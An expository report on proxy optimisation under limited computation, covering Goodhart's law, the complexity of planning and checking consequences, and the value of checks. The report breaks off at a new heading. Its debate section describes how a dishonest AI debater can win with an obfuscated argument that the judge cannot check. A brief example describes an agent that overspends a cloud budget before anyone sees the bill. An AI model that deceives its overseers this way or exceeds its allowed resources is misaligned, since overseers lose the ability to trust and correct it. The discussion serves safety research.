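# Bounded computation and the limits of checking consequences when optimising a proxy

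## The basic ideas of proxies, search and limited computation

To optimise is to choose, from a set of possible actions, the one that scores highest on some measure. People, firms and computer programs all do this, but they seldom score actions on what they ultimately want, because that is usually hard to state, slow to observe or hard to compute. They use a stand-in, or proxy, instead. A school that wants educated pupils tries to raise exam marks, and a central bank that wants low inflation targets the money supply. An action can do well on the proxy and badly on the real goal. An agent with unlimited time could often find this out before acting, but real agents are bounded, meaning that they have limited time, memory and computing power, and they can usually score far more actions than they can examine closely.

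The true objective is what the agent, or the person it acts for, ultimately wants, and a proxy is a measure that the agent optimises in its place. Each action, plan or output that the agent could choose is a candidate, and all the candidates together form the search space. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, similarly describes most optimisation as trying to pick a high-scoring point from a space, where a function gives each point a score. This report also uses the term check for a computation or test that looks for consequences of a candidate that the proxy does not score, and the checker is whoever or whatever carries it out.

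### A hospital rota

Suppose a hospital uses a computer program, the scheduler, to revise its staff rota. The managers have drawn up 40 possible changes, such as starting morning operations an hour earlier or moving a nurse from nights to days. The scheduler can accept or reject each one, so there are 2^40 possible plans, about 1.1 trillion. The hospital's true objective is good care from staff who can sustain the work, and its proxy for that objective is waiting time.

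Scoring one plan for waiting time takes a microsecond, so scoring all of them takes about 13 days. The hospital also has a simulator that works through a plan shift by shift and computes the effects on staff and patients. This takes a second per plan, so running it on every plan would take about 35,000 years. If the hospital needs its rota tomorrow, the scheduler has one day of computing. That is enough to score about 8% of the plans, or to run the simulator on 86,400 of them, which is about eight in every hundred million.

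These figures are invented. A faster computer would take less time, but each additional yes-or-no change doubles the number of plans. With 50 changes instead of 40, scoring alone would take about 36 years.

### Simon on choosing with limited computation

Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, called decision making under such limits bounded rationality. He was arguing against a theory in which a rational agent surveys every alternative, works out what each would lead to and takes the best. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon described what this requires. The agent must specify every possible outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. It must also rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either which one will follow or how probable each one is. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations when a choice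 is at all complex.

His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), traces the shortfall mainly to three things: the agent does not know all the alternatives, is uncertain about relevant outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. A manager who draws up the rota by hand faces all three. She thinks of perhaps a few dozen of the trillion plans, does not know who will fall ill, and cannot follow every knock-on effect from ward to ward, even for a plan she has written out.

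Simon wanted to know how people make choices despite limited computation. He tested one method on two chess positions from the middle of a game, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. He picked a promising move, explored the opponent's replies and dropped the move if a reply spoiled it. He examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This was a rough trial with only one person, and he did not report how good the resulting moves were. Still, it shows how small a part of a search space a person visits, and that chess players already divide their effort between proposing a candidate move and checking it.

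Simon called his stopping rule satisficing: the agent sets a standard, searches until a candidate meets it, and stops. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he takes the first that reaches his price. The standard can move, rising when good offers come easily and falling when they do not. What attracted Simon to the rule was how little it demands. The seller does not have to estimate what another month of searching would bring, which is a hard calculation in itself, and one that an agent already short of computation is badly placed to do. (Whether a rule like this is the best that a given machine could run is a separate question, which theorists study under the name bounded optimality.)

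Simon pointed out that one can settle for less than the full optimum by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a good enough solution for a more realistic one. He thought neither approach was better in general. The hospital's scheduler can use either. With 13 days to spare, it can find the exact optimum for a world in which only waiting matters. Or it can simulate plans one at a time and stop at the first with acceptable waits and no harm to anyone, which takes about 17 minutes on average if one plan in a thousand passes.

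The effect of satisficing depends on what the standard covers. A scheduler that stops at the first plan with waits under four weeks is satisficing, and it will probably avoid the strangest plans in the search space, but it has checked only waiting times. Simon allowed for standards with several parts, all of which a candidate must meet. Adding a part such as "no unsafe shifts" means the scheduler again needs computation to check a plan's consequences.

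Simon also proposed an explanation of where proxies come from. In 1934 and 1935 he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies agreed on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled about whether to spend money on maintenance or play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They could not, because nobody had a formula connecting dollars to the purpose of a playground. So each judged spending by a nearer goal that he could connect to his decisions. One wanted a green space in good repair, and the other wanted supervised children. Simon concluded that organisations do this everywhere, and he counted replacing abstract goals with tangible, measurable ones among the standard ways of making an intractable decision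 tractable. An intractable problem is solvable in principle, but only by known methods that need an amount of computation that grows steeply with the size of the problem. On this view, a proxy reduces the work of making a decision, and agents with limited computation can hardly do without one.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the quantity of money to control inflation. Each chose, from several measures of that quantity, the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

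Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, credits his with the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Most people now know the law in a version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart calls his original sentence a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It doesn't explain why the regularity should collapse, and the word "tend" leaves open how often it does.

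*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives four reasons why optimising a measure can fail to serve the goal behind it. The simplest is called regressional. Suppose the measure M equals the true goal G plus a random error. An agent that picks the candidate with the highest M tends to get both a high G and a large positive error. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate whose M is 10 points above average has an expected G only 5 points above average. When a hospital judges plans by waiting time, some plans look better than they are and others look worse, and the top scorer is probably one that looks better than it is. This problem affects every inexact measure. The damage is modest in this model, because a higher score still means a higher expected G, so the hospital still gains, though less than it hoped.

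Extremal failures can be much worse. They occur when the search reaches candidates unlike the ones on which people learned to trust the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. In the hospital's case, shorter waits may have gone with better care across all the rotas it has ever used. But the best of 86 billion computed plans may owe its short waits to abolishing handovers between shifts, which no past rota tried, so nothing in the hospital's experience supports the link for that plan.

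Causal failures come from acting on the world rather than selecting from it. Suppose wards with many senior nurses used to have short waits and few medical errors, because good staffing produced both. A plan that halves the length of appointments also shortens the waits, but it adds no senior nurses, so short waits stop being a sign of few errors. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a perfect understanding of the system does not prevent this, because the intervention itself changes the relationship. For example, filling a windy valley with windmills slows the wind even if the builder expects it to.

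The adversarial mechanism needs a second agent with goals of its own. For example, ward managers who learn that the scheduler sends staff to the longest queues have a reason to leave treated patients on the list. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant describe it as "supposed". Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target also want to report that they met it, so they may be lenient about manipulation when they notice it.

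The regressional and extremal mechanisms require only selection, so the scheduler can run into both even if no one in the hospital does anything. They are therefore the mechanisms most directly tied to the number of candidates an agent scores. Manheim and Garrabrant expect all these effects to matter more as optimisation becomes more powerful.

### Why a consequence goes unseen

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that a regulator uses a proxy because he does not know enough to act on the true goal. This is often true, but harmful consequences can also go unnoticed for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

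The hospital may lack information. If the scheduler's data don't show that a nurse on Ward 4 is about to retire, no amount of computing will reveal that a plan depends on someone who is leaving. Better data would fix this. Or the hospital may have misstated its objective. If its managers care about staff exhaustion but left this out of the objective, the simulator will correctly predict the exhaustion and the program will give it no weight, as specified. Fixing this requires a better specification.

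The remaining problem is a lack of computation. Demski and Garrabrant describe an imaginary player, Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, which is an empirical question, but he always knows what a given game will do when he presses a given sequence of buttons, because that follows logically and he has already worked it out. Agents in the real world cannot do this because they are smaller than the world they act in, so they can know every premise and still not have worked out the conclusion.

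The scheduler can be in that position. Suppose it has complete and correct records, a flawless simulator and an objective that counts everything the hospital cares about, weighted as the hospital would wish. Suppose also that three of the 40 changes are harmless singly and in pairs, but together leave the emergency department without a senior nurse for an hour every morning. This gap follows from data the scheduler already has, and one second of simulation would reveal it in any plan that contains all three changes. Although its records and objective are correct, the scheduler spends its day scoring plans by waiting time and adopts the one that scores best, which contains all three changes.

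The scheduler should have simulated the winning plan, which would have taken only a second. But it would then have to simulate the runner-up, and how long this goes on depends on how the harm relates to the proxy. Suppose each of the three changes shortens waits by more than the other 37 combined. Every plan with all three then ranks above every plan without, and there are 2^37 such plans, about 137 billion. Going down the ranking at a second per plan, the scheduler would need some 4,400 years to reach the first harmless one. A person who looked at the first ten failures would probably spot what they had in common and rule out every plan that shared it. Whether a shortcut like that exists depends on the structure of the problem, and complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed for computations grow with the size of the problem, gives reasons to expect that it often will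 not.

In this example, a hospital that refuses to use any plan the simulator has not passed comes to no harm, because it falls back on the old rota, though it forgoes the improvement. Too little computation causes harm when the agent acts on an unchecked candidate, or when the check covers only some of the consequences.

### Two opposite effects of limited computation

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a choice concentrates on candidates with high proxy scores. Scoring more candidates increases it, so a shortage of computing power keeps it down. If the plan with the shortest waits is a disaster, a scheduler that scores plans in random order for one day has only about an 8% chance of finding it. The limit on computation protects the hospital only against harmful plans that are rare. An eighth of all plans contain the three dangerous changes above, and a scheduler that scored just 24 random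 plans and took the one with the best proxy score would pick one of these with a probability of about 96%.

The same shortage of computation also limits checking, which hurts the hospital because harmful plans pass unexamined. A faster computer eases the limits on both search and checking, but not necessarily equally. Suppose the hospital buys a computer a thousand times as fast. Scoring every plan now takes about 18 minutes, so the scheduler is certain to find the plan with the shortest waits, even if that plan is disastrous. But checking every plan still takes about 35 years, so a full day of simulation covers fewer than one plan in ten thousand.

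## How hard it is to find a plan and to check its consequences

Suppose an electricity company has to decide which power lines to switch off for maintenance next month. It scores each plan by how much money the plan would save, and it wants to avoid a blackout. A contingency is a set of other lines that fail during the maintenance. The company can ask several similar-sounding questions about a plan, but complexity theory shows that they differ enormously in difficulty.

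### From easy questions to unanswerable ones

A computer can easily check whether the lights would stay on if we carried out a given plan and three particular power lines failed. It works out where the current would flow, and a network twice as large might take four or eight times as long. Theorists call this polynomial growth, because the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.

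Answering "Is there a plan that saves at least a million?" may take much longer, because the company might have to look through a great many plans. But if scoring is quick, anyone shown such a plan can quickly confirm that the answer is yes. NP is the class of questions like this, where every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows whether a computer can also answer every NP question in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think it can't, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whether or not it is in NP.

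A problem can be easy even when its search space is large. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients make about a billion possible salads. If each ingredient adds a fixed amount of taste, a diner can find the best salad by considering each ingredient once and taking everything that tastes good. But if combinations matter, as when sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are both delicious but horrible together, the diner may have to imagine every salad, which would take 34 years at one per second.

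The question "Is it true that no contingency leads from this plan to a blackout?" belongs to the class coNP, in which a "no" answer, rather than a "yes", always has a short proof. Here, a single bad contingency proves that the plan is unsafe. If the plan is safe, there may be no short proof of that. With 200 lines in service, there are 200 single failures, 19,900 pairs and about 10^60 possible sets of failures altogether. Grid operators commonly check that the system survives any single failure, which takes only 200 quick calculations but can miss a pair of failures that causes a blackout. Sometimes a general argument covers every case at once, for example if each town has its own generator. Most theorists believe that such short proofs do not always exist, and that NP and coNP are therefore different classes.

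The company ultimately wants to know whether there is a plan that is safe in every contingency. This question combines the last two and belongs to a complexity class one level above both. Even if the company is given such a plan, confirming that it is safe is still a coNP problem.

The company can also respond as events unfold. It then wants a first move that leaves it a workable second move whatever fails next. That second move must leave a workable third move whatever fails after that, and so on. When the number of rounds grows with the problem, questions of this form lead to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all the classes discussed so far.

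Now suppose the plan is a program that will run the grid indefinitely, and the company asks whether it will ever cut the power to a hospital. No method can answer this correctly for every program. For any program Q, one can write a controller that runs Q and cuts the hospital's power if and only if Q halts. A method that always answered the company's question correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the company's question is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. A time limit makes the question decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit, but it may have to do so for every possible input.

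### What theorists have proved about planning

The best-known planning results concern STRIPS, a formal language for planning problems that dates from 1971. In STRIPS the world is a list of facts, each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make facts true or false. The agent knows the starting state exactly, and nothing happens by chance. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. It stays that hard even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, and the preconditions only require facts to be true.

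Bylander's proof encodes a computer as a planning problem. The facts represent the contents of the computer's memory, and each action carries out one step of its program, so a plan exists exactly if the program reaches its final state. Plans can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes 2^n − 1 moves for n discs, so 40 discs need over a trillion moves.

Yet a planner can solve the problem with little memory. To find out whether a million steps can lead from state A to state B, it can try each possible halfway state and check whether half a million steps can lead from A to that state, and another half million from there to B. It splits each half in the same way, and after 20 splits only single actions are left. The planner never has to remember more than a few dozen states, though the search may take an astronomically long time.

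The problem gets easier if actions only make facts true and never make them false. A plan then never needs more steps than there are facts, and the problem becomes NP-complete. If preconditions also only require facts to be true, it can be solved in polynomial time. According to *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012), practical planners exploit such easier versions. A popular method estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving a simplified problem that leaves out whatever an action makes false. This estimate is itself a proxy, and it is easier to compute because it omits those effects. The planner still has to test the finished plan against the full rules, which it can do by stepping through the plan if it is not too long.

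Deciding whether a short plan exists can be harder than deciding whether any plan exists. When actions have no preconditions, deciding whether any plan exists takes polynomial time, but Bylander proved that deciding whether one exists within a given number of steps is NP-complete if actions can have two effects. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026) proves that planning is PSPACE-complete even if each action has one effect and at most two preconditions, which refutes a conjecture of Bylander's. The case of one precondition and one effect is still open.

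STRIPS leaves out chance. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied an agent whose actions lead to new states with known probabilities and bring rewards. If the agent always sees which state it is in, it can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. This can still be impractical, since 40 yes-or-no facts make about a trillion states. If the agent gets only partial information about the state and acts for a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far, and with two possible observations per step there are about a billion possible histories after 30 steps.

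One way to reduce this difficulty is to consider only policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy falls into a class below PSPACE, but that calculating the expected reward of a given policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A PP problem is, roughly, to decide whether most of an exponentially large set of cases have some property. So working out how well even a short plan will do on average can be harder than a typical NP search.

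Planning under uncertainty is undecidable when there is no time limit. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves this for agents that act over an infinite or indefinite period and have only probabilistic information about the state. No algorithm can always tell whether such an agent has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Approximation is also impossible in general if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the agent instead discounts later rewards at a fixed rate, it can ignore everything after some date and know how large its error can be.

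Even in a simple world, it can be impossible to compute whether a good enough plan exists. Rote, in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructed a system with seven states and completely known rules. Someone feeds it a sequence of symbols, each of which moves it at random to a new state, and wants it to end in a particular state with a probability above one in seven. No algorithm can tell, for every set of starting probabilities, whether some sequence achieves this. The difficulty arises only because the sequence can be any length.

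Checking a plan often means estimating how probable a bad outcome is. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on a few others, called its parents. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode any puzzle about satisfying a set of logical conditions. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, reviews the results that followed. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in general. But in 1997 they found a fast randomised method for networks in which the probability of each outcome never changes by too large a factor when its parents change. Huggins concludes that determinism makes the problem hard, because a network needs nearly deterministic variables to encode a logical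 puzzle. The electricity company's grid has many such variables, because equipment like circuit breakers trips whenever the current passes a limit.

### Stenseke on perfect moral machines

Stenseke applies results like these to ethics by asking how much computation a machine would need to find exact solutions to the problems a moral theory raises. A consequentialist machine, which judges actions by their outcomes, has to compare combinations of actions, infer what causes what, and plan in a changing world that it sees only in part. Stenseke also finds difficulties with the alternatives. A machine that follows duties has to apply general rules, reason logically about them and interpret their moral terms, and one that acquires virtues from experience faces the computational demands of learning. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

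The argument depends heavily on the word "perfect", because Stenseke mainly considers exact solutions. He acknowledges that many problems with intractable exact solutions have good approximations that a computer can find in polynomial time. A machine can also solve small cases of intractable problems by brute force, and the NP-complete problems would all become tractable if P turned out to equal NP. Only the undecidable problems justify "impossible" without qualification. The argument also applies to people, since their computation is limited too. It is a good reason not to expect any bounded agent to find the morally best action every time, but we can't infer from it how far short such an agent will fall or whether its mistakes will be serious.

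### A seller who hides bad assets

In finance, the cost of having too little computing power can be measured in money. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and colleagues (2010) considered a bank that sells derivatives backed by pools of assets, such as mortgages. The bank knows which assets are bad ("lemons"), but the buyers do not. Economists had argued that pooling protects buyers because a few lemons make little difference to a large pool. Arora and colleagues showed that this protection can fail if the buyers have limited computing power.

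Suppose, with invented figures, that each derivative depends on 100 assets. A sound asset defaults half the time, independently of the others, and a lemon always defaults. The derivative pays in full if at most 60 assets default, and nothing otherwise. It pays about 98% of the time with no lemons, about 97% with three, and only 14% with 30. If the bank spreads its lemons evenly, buyers lose very little. If it packs them into a few derivatives, those become worth far less, while the others become only about a percentage point more likely to pay. The bank can still sell them all at the same price if buyers can't tell which derivatives hold the lemons.

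Buyers can see which assets back which derivatives, and in the model one asset can back several. Packing gives the tampered derivatives more assets in common than chance would produce. To find ten tampered derivatives among 1,000 by brute force, buyers would have to examine about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten. Simple tests, such as looking for assets that turn up too often, catch a clumsy bank. But if the bank is careful and the numbers are suitable, nobody knows a fast way to distinguish its choices from an honest random assignment, and Arora and colleagues assume that none exists.

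A buyer with unlimited computation would find the tampering from the same public information, so the buyers lack computation rather than data. Detection is also assumed to be hard for typical random assignments, not just a few contrived ones, which makes this case more worrying than most of the planning results. This hardness is still an unproved assumption in a model, and it is not evidence that any bank behaved this way. Buyers can also easily avoid the risk by insisting that a public lottery, rather than the bank, assign assets to derivatives, which leaves no tampering to detect.

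### Is checking easier than finding?

The P ≠ NP conjecture supports the claim that where checking a solution is easy, finding one can be much harder. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. The conjecture doesn't support the common claim that checking is easier than finding in general, because NP by definition contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check.

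Halting programs are a counterexample to the slogan that checking is easier than finding. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. An obvious objection is that the writer has to produce only one program, which he chooses, while the checker has to deal with every program that anyone could write. The checker's job becomes much easier if she can reject whatever she doesn't understand. For instance, she can accept only programs without loops or recursion, or ask the writer for a proof that his program halts and reject any proof that is too long to follow.

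A checker is sound if it never passes a harmful candidate, and complete if it passes every harmless one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker for programs that is both. It does not rule out a sound one, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. A sound checker's practical value depends on how many useful candidates it rejects, and a planner can reduce that number by keeping to plans that are easy to check. Many websites do this with user comments. Verifying that arbitrary web code is harmless is difficult, so these sites accept only a simple markup language that leaves little room for harm. Users lose some freedom in formatting, which hardly matters. A similar restriction could matter more for a hospital or an army, because some of the best plans may be ones that nobody can verify.

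But rejecting doubtful cases doesn't help with a flawed candidate that looks fine. If someone is searching for candidates that will get past the checker, the ones she sees will tend to be those that exploit her mistakes. In software security, for example, an attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to worry about the whole program. Once somebody points out a hole, though, it is usually easy to confirm, because they can demonstrate the attack. This is the coNP pattern again, in which there is short evidence of a flaw when one exists, but there may be no short evidence that a program has no flaws. A company that fixes every reported hole will have safer software, but it won't know whether any holes remain.

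I think whether it is harder to find a plan or to check its consequences depends on what one is checking for. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei collects examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are harder to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet made up in a few seconds may take years to test. Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and a programmer with enough good test cases can check code without reading it.

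A layperson can see whether a site like Instagram loads photos, but not whether it leaks passwords or how it affects teenagers who use it for five years. Checking such a site is therefore harder than Wei suggests when he writes that engineers need years to build one but any layperson can quickly verify that it works properly. Wei also argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI systems will get better at making the photos load sooner than they get better at avoiding leaks and harm to users, unless somebody finds an easy way to check for those too.

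### Debate between two advisers

A weak checker can sometimes verify claims that it could never work out alone. In an interactive proof, the checker questions a powerful adviser that it doesn't trust, choosing its questions partly at random so that it will almost certainly catch a false claim. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can settle any question in PSPACE. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method for supervising AI systems, in which two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge.

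Suppose Alice claims that the electricity company can keep the lights on whatever happens, if it responds properly to each failure, and Bob denies it. Bob names a first failure, Alice names the company's response, Bob names a second failure, and so on for 20 rounds. The judge then checks only whether the lights are on in the final state of the grid. If Alice's claim is true, she has a good response at every step. If it is false, Bob can always name a failure that leads towards a blackout. With ten options at each turn there are 10^40 possible sequences, but the judge examines only one. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with only polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. The same judge could settle only questions in NP if given a single written argument instead.

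Optimal play is a demanding condition. Debate moves the hard computation from the judge to the debaters, which helps only to the extent that they can do it. Bob has to find the fatal sequence of failures, and if he can't, Alice wins with a false claim.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, described a related weakness after trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Suppose he claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. He says that if it were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. He then splits that range in half and asserts that neither half contains such a factor. His opponent knows that one of these assertions is false, because a standard test can show that a number is not prime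 without revealing its factors. But to expose him she has to pick the false half, then the false quarter, and so on about a thousand times, which amounts to factoring the number. No known method can factor suitably chosen numbers of this size on ordinary computers. If she guesses, she will almost certainly end up disputing something true.

Here she can win by presenting the primality test, but in other subjects she may be able to say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A judge who accepts this complaint will throw out honest arguments that are long, while dismissing it will let dishonest ones through.

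Later work has found conditions under which the honest debater can win without superhuman effort. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols for questions that a polynomial-time computation can settle, if necessary by consulting human judgement. The honest debater only has to carry out that computation, even if the dishonest one has far more computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, has one debater break a claim into parts and the other assign probabilities to them. The honest debater needs about as much computation as the opponent, provided that tiny errors in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. I find these results encouraging, but they don't cover a harm that neither debater can find, and the second result's condition may fail for the kind of long,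 delicate argument that caused the problem.

### How much worst-case hardness proves

Nearly all of these hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that bounded agents cannot check the consequences of what they do. A problem counts as intractable if every method is slow on some instances, even if those instances almost never come up. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planning systems work well in practice even though the general planning problem is PSPACE-complete. It reports Bylander's explanation that successful planners rely on methods suited to their domain. Bylander also accepted that methods which solve most instances efficiently are a valid approach when partial or approximate solutions will do.

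People sometimes use "NP-hard" too loosely in discussions of Goodhart's law. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, David Manheim argues that causal mistakes are especially difficult to avoid because inferring causal structure is NP-hard, and that building AI won't change this. A commenter asked in what sense it is NP-hard, since one can embed a hard puzzle in almost any rich enough problem. Manheim pointed to a paper on the subject and said that complexity was not his area. I think the commenter had a point. Some versions of the problem are NP-hard, but this doesn't show that the causal questions a government or a hospital faces are among the hard instances. Manheim's other argument, that getting causes right may require testing every combination of factors, seems stronger to me because faster computers can't supply the results of those experiments.

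Most of the hardness results also don't apply to approximate checks. Dagum and Luby's theorem shows that approximating probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, but their later method is fast for networks without extreme probabilities. A checker often needs much less than a good approximation, because finding one serious harm is enough to reject a plan. If a plan causes blackouts in a tenth of all contingencies, 50 random simulations will reveal at least one blackout about 99.5% of the time. Harms that occur only in rare combinations of circumstances are much harder to find by random simulation.

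How hard a plan is to check therefore depends a good deal on where it comes from. If nobody is trying to hide anything and the plan resembles earlier ones, I expect ordinary checks to work much better than the theorems suggest. A seller with lemons to hide has a strong incentive to produce one of the hard instances. An optimiser that just maximises a proxy has no such motive, but it may still find an unusual plan, and the shortcuts that worked on familiar plans may not be valid for it.

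## How an agent with limited computation should decide what to check

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but never worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

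The designers' next robot, R1D1, deduces the side effects of a plan before it acts. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about the wheels. So the designers build R2D1 to identify irrelevant implications and ignore them. R2D1 sits outside the room, listing thousands of implications to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

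Deciding what to ignore also takes computation, and Dennett's robot R2D1 spent all its time on it. An agent saves no computation if it examines every consequence to decide which ones to check. Dennett concludes that a robot has to work with a well-chosen part of its knowledge, and that it can't choose that part by going through everything it knows.

Better data would not have saved the robots. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 perfectly accurate probabilities for every effect of its action that it could detect. It would then know that the wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864 and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997, but it would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others before time ran out.

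Dennett calls this the frame problem, a name he borrowed from a narrower puzzle in logic. A programmer who describes the effects of actions in classical logic must also state what each action leaves unchanged, for example that moving a cup does not change its colour. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that can take nearly 100,000 statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* regards the logical puzzle as more or less solved, because logicians have found ways to let a program assume that things stay the same unless it has evidence otherwise. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complains that philosophers now use the term for objections that are only superficially related. But Dennett's difficulty is real whatever it is called, and solving the logical puzzle does not remove it.

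Many AI programs save computation by updating only the facts that an action directly changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard records only the cup's new position. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now has the wrong position for the spoon, which is the same mistake R1 made. Other researchers gave their programs stereotypes of familiar situations, so that a program in a kitchen would automatically attend to whatever usually matters in kitchens. Dennett thought this worked well when the world fitted the stereotype, but that otherwise the programs behaved like insects following a fixed routine in circumstances where it fails.

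The philosopher Jerry Fodor compared the problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. He objected that simply imposing a limit on an agent's thinking leaves open where that limit should be. In principle, decision theory can be used to set the limit: the agent should stop when the likely benefit of further thought no longer justifies the time and computation it would take.

### What a check is worth

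In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, 1995). An agent that is rational in this sense keeps thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth the extra time.

The value of a computation is the expected gain from making a better choice, minus any loss from running the computation, including loss from delay. The gain is how much better the agent's choice after the computation would be than the one it would make now. Proving that the walls will keep their colour gains R1D1 nothing, because it would pull the wagon out whatever the answer was.

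Leaving aside its cost, a computation can't have negative value for an agent that reasons correctly, since the agent can always ignore the result. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler describes similar lore among decision theorists that a rational person never turns down free information. On this view, apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning.

A rule for checks follows from the definition. Suppose an agent has chosen a candidate and can either act on it at once or check it first. Let p be the probability that the candidate is harmful and d the probability that the check detects the harm if it is there. If the check does detect it, the agent falls back on something safe and avoids a loss L. This happens with probability p × d, so the check saves p × d × L on average. If the check costs c, it is worth doing when

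p × d × L > c.

If a candidate has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, a check has a detection rate of 0.8, and the avoidable loss is 10,000 units, the check is worth up to 8 units. If the candidate passes, the probability that it is harmful drops to about 0.0002, so a second independent check of the same quality is worth only 1.6 units.

This version of the rule leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check also rejects 1% of harmless candidates, and each wrongly rejected candidate would have brought a benefit of 500. False alarms then reduce the average benefit by about 5 units per check, so the value of the check falls from 8 to 3. If each wrongly rejected candidate would have brought 1,000, the reduction would be about 10. Since only about 7% of alarms in this example are genuine, the agent would then do better to ignore them and go ahead, so the check would have no value.

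A check can use much more than computing time. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an AI agent also decides how much money and human attention to use on a decision, and how much risk to take. Asking a person to approve every step takes hardly any computing, but it uses up the attention they will need for the step that matters. Foster also describes an agent that monitors a company's cloud computing and responds to faults by itself. The company sees the bill only after the agent has exceeded its budget. A check this late can prevent only the losses still to come, which makes L smaller.

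### The probability of harm in a selected candidate

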